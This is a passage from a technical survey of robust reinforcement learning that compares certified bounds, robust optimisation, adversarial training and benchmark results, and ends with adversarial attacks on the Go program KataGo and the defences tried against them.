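Suppose the true probabilities in each state are within a total variation distance $\delta$ of the nominal ones, and let $H$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of $h$. Replacing $\hat P$ with the true kernel then changes the sum by at most $\delta H$. If we add up the equation over a long run, the $h$ terms cancel except for the first and last, so the average reward is at least

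$$\rho-\delta H.$$

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this bound for the policy that is optimal under the nominal kernel. The same proof works for any finished policy whose long-run average does not depend on where it starts. The proof does not require the true kernel to stay the same, so the bound also covers an adversary that changes the kernel at every step.

For example, a policy with an average reward of 0.8 and an $H$ of 5 is guaranteed at least 0.7 when $\delta=0.02$. A policy that recovers quickly from any state has a small $H$, so its guaranteed reward is closer to its average reward.

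For discounted returns, *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives a bound for kernels within a Kullback-Leibler distance $\epsilon$ of the nominal one. Pinsker's inequality limits their total variation distance to $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. The loss is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2}}\;\bigl(\max_s V(s)-\min_s V(s)\bigr),$$

where $V$ contains the policy's nominal values. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon=0.0008$, the loss is at most 9.9 if the values differ by no more than 5. If we know nothing about the values, we have to assume that they differ by up to 100. The bound is then 198, which is more than the highest possible return. For a large neural network policy, engineers can usually only estimate the values, and a bound based on estimates is not a proof.

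Control theory also offers certificates of stability instead of return. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) considers a pendulum whose motor torque may be wrong by up to 25% at any moment. The method certifies a set of starting angles and speeds from which the controller keeps the pendulum stable. The area of this set was 6.0, compared with 0.80 for an older method based on matrix inequalities.

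The class includes motors that are always weak and motors whose strength fluctuates. But the error is proportional to the torque, so it disappears when the motor is off. A pendulum that is longer than expected swings differently even with the motor off, so the certificate does not cover it.

### How loose the bounds are

Smoothing certificates weaken quickly as the budget grows. In the pole example, doubling the budget from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the guaranteed success rate from 80% to 44%. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, see this decline as an obstacle to using policy smoothing in practice.

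The formula can't be improved without knowing more about the task, because *Policy Smoothing* describes a one-step game that attains the bound exactly. In that game, the agent earns a reward only if its first noisy reading is below a threshold. Most real tasks are less fragile. The method gave a useful certificate for a single point of Pong but not for a full game, which lasts until one player has 21 points. The formula allows for the possibility that one false observation ruins every later point, but in Pong a false observation mostly affects the current point.

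Suppose an attacker uses the numbers from the pole example against a Pong agent, spending 0.2 on each of 25 points for a total budget of 1. If the points were independent, the agent would still win at least 80% of them, but the certificate for the total budget guarantees less than 0.1%.

The certificates can still be informative. In experiments on a single point of Pong and on pole balancing, the certified return of the smoothed agents was higher than the measured return of undefended agents under attack. The smoothed agents also did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The paper leaves open whether this was because the bounds were loose or the attacks were weak.

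Later work showed that attacks on smoothed agents can be weak. Older attacks ignore the noise the agent adds, so Sun, Gao and Weng designed one that accounts for it. They tested both kinds on their own smoothed agents, with the same limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel.

| Game | No attack | Older gradient attack | Attack designed for noisy agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
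| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

On Freeway, the older attack leaves the agent's score almost unchanged, while the newer one removes four fifths of it. These attacks have a limit per step instead of a total budget, so the table does not measure how loose the whole-run certificates are. But it suggests that better attacks would close part of the gap.

Researchers have also raised the certified bounds. Mu and colleagues report tighter bounds than *Policy Smoothing* for the same Euclidean budgets. The improvement must come from better use of a limited number of test runs, because a one-step game can attain the *Policy Smoothing* bound at every reward threshold at once. *CAMP in the Odyssey* instead trains the policy to widen the gap between the values of its best and second-best actions. This doubled the certified return in one version of the pole-balancing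 task, but the gains on video games were smaller, and training took about twice as long on most tasks.

Another objection is that nearly all these certificates use norm balls, which limit the size of a change but not what it does. Mu and colleagues extended the method to attackers that replace a limited number of actions, but this also limits only quantity. A norm ball covers every sufficiently small change, including ones that nobody thought of, but harmless changes can be large. A slight tilt of a camera may alter more pixels than erasing the ball from a frame of Pong, so a norm ball big enough to include the tilt would also let the adversary erase the ball.

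## Robust optimisation and adversarial training compared

An engineer can compute a certificate for any trained policy but still has to decide how to train the policy. The methods described so far differ in what they cover, what they prove and how they usually fail.

| Method | Adversary class covered | Proven result | Assumptions | Cost | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust optimisation on a finite model | The stated uncertainty set, or its rectangular extension | The best possible guarantee | The computer can list every state, and the true kernel is in the set | Little more than ordinary planning for simple rectangular sets, NP-hard for linked sets in general | The true kernel is outside the set, or the set makes the agent too cautious |
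| Deep-learning approximations of it | A stated range of simulator settings | Usually none for the finished policy | The value estimates are accurate | Millions of simulated steps | The estimated worst case is not the real one |
| Adversarial training | Whatever the adversary can do in the simulator | None, except in simple cases such as linear systems | The adversary finds the damaging disturbances | About twice ordinary training | A new adversary of the same kind beats the agent |
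| Penalty methods | The class that the penalty implies | Exact equivalence for some classes, a loose bound for others | The implied class contains the real danger | Little more than ordinary training | The implied class leaves out the real danger |
| Certificates | A stated class, most often small false observations | A lower bound for one finished policy | Test conditions match those in use | Up to thousands of test runs | The bound is too low to be useful |

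Only robust optimisation on a finite model finds the policy with the best guarantee. But it stores a value for every state, and most realistic problems have far too many states for that. Each observation of the simulated robot HalfCheetah contains 17 numbers, and dividing each number into ten levels would give $10^{17}$ states. To apply robust optimisation to such robots, researchers have to approximate it with neural networks.

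### How deep approximations lose the guarantee

Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, introduced M2TD3, one of the methods in the earlier comparison of fast and slow adversaries. It aims to solve

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\omega\in\Omega}\ J_\omega(\mu),$$

where $\omega$ is a list of physical parameters such as mass and friction, $\Omega$ is their permitted range, and $J_\omega(\mu)$ measures how well policy $\mu$ does under $\omega$. In this original version, the parameters are unknown but stay fixed for a whole run.

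The method approximates each part of this problem. One neural network estimates the value $Q(s,a,\omega)$ of every action under every parameter setting. The algorithm also keeps a guess $\hat\omega$ at the worst parameters. It adjusts $\hat\omega$ in small steps to lower the estimated value while adjusting the policy to raise that value.

This can fail if the network misjudges the values, because $\hat\omega$ then moves towards parameters that only look harmful. Even with correct values, small steps may lead to a setting that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the range. The agent then becomes robust near $\hat\omega$ but may remain weak elsewhere.

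Tanabe and colleagues reduce the second problem by keeping five guesses and training against the worst of them. They replace a guess that is too close to another or is rarely the worst. On a pole-balancing task with an unknown pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one guess, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The adversary class was the same each time, so the extra guesses helped remove weaknesses that training with a single guess had left in the agent.

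The researchers ran each finished policy at ten evenly spaced values of each parameter and reported the lowest average return. For a pole mass between 1 and 31, these values are more than 3 units apart, and the policy might fail somewhere between them. The lowest reported return therefore estimates an upper bound on the true worst-case return, as does the return from a test against a learned adversary.

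### Returns on shared tasks

Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with domain randomisation, which aims for a high average return over the permitted parameters, on 19 tasks built from six simulated robots. M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return on 13 of them, and domain randomisation had the higher average return on 13. The table gives the results for the version of each task with the most uncertain parameters.

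| Robot | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, domain randomisation | Average, M2TD3 | Average, domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 100 | −320 | 2,660 | 3,620 |
| HalfCheetah | 930 | 1,090 | 3,790 | 5,540 |
| Hopper | 284 | 210 | 850 | 1,500 |
| HumanoidStandup | 62,000 | 54,100 | 109,000 | 104,000 |
| InvertedPendulum | 356 | 57 | 613 | 918 |
| Walker | 1,940 | 1,320 | 4,270 | 4,480 |

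Training for the worst case usually improves a policy's worst-case return, but the improvement can be small compared with the remaining gap to its average return. On Ant, M2TD3 raises the worst-case return from −320 to 100, while its average return is 2,660.

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) turned these tasks into a public benchmark, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, and added two forms of adversarial training. The adversary pushes on the robot in RARL, the method of Pinto and colleagues, and disturbs every action in the model of Tessler and colleagues. The scores are averages over five robots on the same scale as before, with ordinary training at 0 and M2TD3 at 1.

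| Method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Disturbed actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

RARL improves worst-case performance but lowers average performance compared with ordinary training. Training with disturbed actions seems to worsen both, although most of its low worst-case score comes from one robot, HumanoidStandup, without which the score would be about −0.18. The results also vary so much between training runs that Zouitine and colleagues warn against firm conclusions on many of the tasks.

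The benchmark favours M2TD3 and domain randomisation, because both train on the same masses and friction coefficients that the tests change. An adversary that disturbs actions prepares the agent for these changes only indirectly. The suite also leaves out methods that train only on the nominal model. These methods have a firmer mathematical basis but, according to Zouitine and colleagues, perform worse. The suite therefore compares adversarial training with only one kind of approximate robust optimisation.

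The ordinary agent is at a particular disadvantage on Hopper because it trains with a torso mass of 3.53, while the tests only use masses from 0.1 to 3. The nominal model therefore lies outside the uncertainty set. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes such benchmarks as promising but immature and not yet widely used.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) made a much broader comparison, testing 14 robust methods and 6 ordinary ones under 220 disturbances on tasks that included walking, handling objects and driving. It counted domain randomisation among the robust methods and sorted the disturbances into four levels of severity. Both groups scored lower as the disturbances grew more severe. On a scale where 0 and 100 are reference returns for each task, the robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest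 level. Their lead was smallest, at 5.1 points, at the most severe level, where agents most needed protection.

### Varying form and budget separately

Testing whether form matters more than size requires experiments that change one and hold the other constant. Tanabe and colleagues made such a comparison, although they did not present it that way. They tested two methods with the same base learning algorithm and the same range of parameters. M2-DDPG, a simpler version of M2TD3, assumes that the parameters stay fixed during a run, while M3DDPG assumes that the adversary will pick the worst parameters again at the next step.

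Two of the robots appear with both a wide and a narrow range for one parameter. The table gives the lowest average return over the fixed values in each test.

| Robot and range | Trained for fixed parameters | Trained for changing parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, narrow | 4,510 | 1,260 |
| HalfCheetah, wide | 2,240 | −130 |
| Hopper, narrow | 1,400 | 1,390 |
| Hopper, wide | 538 | 414 |

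The claim that the adversary's form matters more than its size holds on HalfCheetah but not on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, allowing the parameter to change lowers the return by 3,250 in the narrow range and 2,370 in the wide one, while widening the range lowers it by 2,270 when the parameter is fixed and 1,390 when it changes. On Hopper, allowing the parameter to change makes a difference of only 10 or 124, while widening the range lowers the return by 862 or 976.

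Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because widening the range makes both the training and the test harder, whereas changing the form affects only the training. The two changes also have no common unit. A slightly wider range would have barely lowered performance, and a much wider one might have made the task impossible, so which effect looks larger depends partly on the ranges the researchers chose.

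It is clearer which form of adversary gives better results. The agent trained for fixed parameters had the higher worst-case return on 17 of the 19 tasks. The earlier result from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* suggests a reason. An adversary that chooses again at every step can be as powerful as one with a separate parameter for every state and action, so training against it prepares the agent for conditions that the tests never include. *Robust dynamic programming* nevertheless preferred the changing adversary because finding the best policy against a fixed one is NP-hard, a reason quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024). A deep-learning method does not find an exact solution anyway, so this difficulty is a weaker reason to accept a more cautious policy.

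The algorithm's search method can matter as much as the adversary's form or budget. Tanabe and colleagues also adapted RARL to use the same base learning algorithm as M2-DDPG and to choose fixed parameters from the same ranges. Its worst-case return was lower than that of M2-DDPG on all 19 tasks. On HalfCheetah with the narrow range, the adapted RARL scored −520 and M2-DDPG scored 4,510.

They blame RARL's habit of optimising each side while the other stays frozen, and they illustrate the problem with a simple game. The agent chooses $x$ to maximise

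$$y^2-x^2+\alpha xy,$$

and the adversary chooses $y$ to minimise it. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. The agent's best response to $y$ is $x=\alpha y/2$, and the adversary's best response to $x$ is $y=-\alpha x/2$, so each full round multiplies $x$ by $-\alpha^2/4$. With $\alpha=3$ and a start at $x=1$, the adversary moves to −1.5, the agent to −2.25 and the adversary to about 3.4. The choices keep growing. If both sides instead take small steps at the same time, they spiral in towards the equilibrium. Real implementations of RARL usually stop each side's turn early, which helps, but its value estimate also ignores the adversary's current choice, so the agent's learning problem keeps changing.

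The size of a change to a robot's camera images can, alone, be a poor predictor of how much the change harms performance. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to insert a battery into a computer mouse, then altered its camera images. Blur that changed the images by only 13% cut its performance to about a third, while a brightness change about seven times as large had almost no effect.

### Agents that meet a different adversary

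An agent trained against one kind of disturbance may also withstand another. In the experiments described earlier, Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents against altered actions and tested them with changed masses and friction. They also trained other agents with domain randomisation over the exact range of masses and friction used in the first test, and expected these agents to be hard to beat.

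| Robot and test | Five action adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, uneven friction | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and friction | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, uneven friction | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, mass and friction | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, uneven friction | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Domain randomisation did better on Hopper and Ant but much worse on HalfCheetah, even though it had trained on the test conditions. Its policy had learned to do well at low friction at the expense of other conditions. When the researchers moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. Training on the right form of disturbance therefore does not prevent the training process from settling on a poor policy.

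Chen and colleagues found more generally that the disturbance a method targets does not reliably predict where it does best. Among methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, domain randomisation was strongest against changed dynamics, which it targets, and also against delays before an action takes effect. An agent trained against false observations, with a smoothness penalty, did best against both false observations and altered actions. This fits the earlier argument that a false observation affects the system only through the agent's action.

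Combined disturbances were harder, and both the strongest method trained in a simulator and the strongest trained on recorded data fell below half of their undisturbed scores. On Hopper, delays alone reduced the score by about two thirds. Delays are common in real machines, but few of the adversary classes in the theory include them.

A robust method can do worse than ordinary training. In *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) tested agents on a simulated motorway against an attacker that falsified observations to change the agent's action as much as possible at each step.

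| Training method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.8 | 13.6 |
| CARRL | 24.4 | 4.9 |
| Radial | 28.6 | 2.4 |
| WocaR-RL | 21.5 | 6.2 |
| A3B | 23.8 | 23.2 |

CARRL builds on the method of Lütjens and colleagues, which chooses actions by their lower bounds. A3B, developed by Belaire and colleagues, estimates which true states an attacker would have disguised as the current observation, then favours actions that lose little if the observation is false. Belaire and colleagues argue that methods such as Radial and WocaR-RL, which try to keep the agent's actions stable, make an attack less likely to succeed but leave the agent in risky situations when one does. The ordinary agent scored higher under attack than the other three methods, but its score varied enormously, so this lead is uncertain.

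Belaire and colleagues also say that training against known adversaries often fails to protect agents against new ones. None of the agents in their experiments had trained against a learned attacker, so those experiments do not test this claim.

### Adapting during use

A policy with the best worst case can waste reward when conditions are mild. In the earlier example of two gaits, the careful gait has the better guarantee if the wind can be moderate, but it earns 3 less than the fast one on every calm day. A robot that has learned both gaits could find out which suits the current weather.

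Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, develop this idea for agents that face false observations. Before each run, the agent picks a policy, and after the run it sees only the reward. Its regret after $T$ runs is

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[R(\pi,\nu_t)-R(\pi_t,\nu_t)\bigr],$$

where $\nu_t$ is the attacker in run $t$ and $\pi_t$ the policy that the agent used. Low regret means that the agent did almost as well as if it had known the best single policy for these attackers in advance.

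If the agent has to compete with every possible policy, no algorithm can always keep the regret small in a reasonable number of runs. This holds even when the attacker can only choose between the true state and one false one. Liu and colleagues therefore prepare a small set of $n$ policies. The agent picks among them at random and gradually favours those that have earned more. For runs of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per run is then at most

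$$2H\sqrt{\frac{n\log n}{T}}+\text{gap}.$$

The gap is the largest loss, against any attacker, that can result from leaving a better policy out of the set. With five policies, the bound's first term is 18% of the highest possible return after 1,000 runs and 1.8% after 100,000. Adaptation therefore suits a machine that repeats a short task many times. The bound also covers only the average across runs. While the robot tries its fast gait, it may earn 2 on a windy day, less than the 6 that the careful gait guarantees.

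The algorithm builds the set from one policy by repeatedly adding the policy that offers the largest improvement over every mixture of the existing ones against some attacker. It stops when the improvement is small enough. In theory, this always produces a finite set with a small gap, but the set has to be large for some problems with only two states and two actions. The practical version for neural networks estimates the improvement from below, so it may stop too early. On simulated robots, it improved returns with and without attacks.

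In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) let agents adapt within a single run. An attacker may have taken control of one member of a team, and the others don't know which member it is or what the attacker wants. They start with a probability for each possibility and update these probabilities as they watch each other's behaviour.

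Since there may be infinitely many kinds of attacker, Kazari and Dán group them by severity. If a reference team earns $V_{\max}$ without an attack, $V_{\min}$ under the worst one and $V$ under a particular attack, the severity of that attack is

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

One method divides a scale of attacker severity from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal parts and trains the team against the worst attacker in each part. If the team knew it faced an attacker in part $k$ and used the best policy for that part, its regret would be at most $k/K$ times $V_{\max}-V_{\min}$. With $V_{\max}=100$, $V_{\min}=20$ and $K=4$, the limit is 20 for the mildest attackers and 80 for the most severe. A policy trained only for the worst case has a limit of 80 against all of them.

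Severity measures how much harm an attack does but gives little information about how it does it. A captured robot that stands still may do as much harm as one that blocks its teammates, yet require a different response. Kazari and Dán prove that attackers with different severities must behave differently, but the proven difference can be tiny. With a discount factor of 0.99, if two attacks' effects on the return differ by 10, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between their actions is only guaranteed to be at least 0.005, a difference that would be hard to notice. In experiments, their method nevertheless did better than earlier ones against a wide range of attacks, so grouping attackers by severity seems to provide more variety than the proof guarantees.

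### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In the two-player board game Go, the adversary class is every opponent that plays legal moves, and there is no budget to set. A program faces the same class in training and in use, so its failures cannot result from a badly chosen class.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns mainly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat it and won more than 97% of games. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe until it can no longer prevent their capture. The same strategy beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it.

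Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer had begun to start a small share of its practice games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions with such rings.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo.
- They also built a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual network design was to blame.

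The first two defences worked well against adversaries that KataGo had already faced. It no longer lost to the original adversary, and in each of the nine rounds it learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest one. But new adversaries could still beat it. The table also shows how many positions the defended program searched before each move, since more search makes it stronger. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions per move.

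| Defence | New adversary's strategy | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
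| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacks also took little computation. The adversary that won 91% of its games needed 6% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the one that won 81% needed less than 5%. Most of the successful strategies were variations on the original ring. A human who understands the trick can handle all of them, but KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular rings instead of the general danger.

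The defences made some attacks harder. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, the original adversary won 97% of games against the undefended program, while the separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% against the program from the nine rounds. But with less search, the defended program was no harder to exploit. Training the new adversary to beat it took even less computation than training the original one to beat the undefended KataGo.

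Tseng and colleagues see two possible ways forward. The first is to train against more attacks. Defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, so training against a large enough variety might eventually cover them all. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence in their nine rounds. The second is to have a program learn from the start against a population of different strategies, instead of mainly against itself.

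### The case for adversarial training

Supporters of adversarial training can reply that nobody could have computed an exact solution for Go or for a walking robot, and that it should be compared with other methods that work at this scale, which have no guarantee either. Adversarial training needs only a simulator and a learning algorithm, and it can use better algorithms as they become available.

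With adversarial training, the engineer also doesn't have to specify an uncertainty set. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 need a range for every uncertain parameter, and a poor choice of range alone made domain randomisation fail on HalfCheetah. An adversary that pushes on a robot can reproduce the effects of many errors that nobody listed, as Morimoto and Doya showed with a pendulum. But the engineer still has to decide where and how hard the adversary may push, which defines an adversary class even if nobody describes it mathematically. The poor results for disturbed actions in the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite suggest that this decision can matter as much as the choice of an explicit set.

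A learned adversary is useful even when the trained agent is still fragile. KataGo's developer had no reason to suspect the ring attack before an adversary found it, and no one could have listed it in advance as a disturbance to guard against. An adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo also shows that KataGo's guaranteed win rate is at most 3%.
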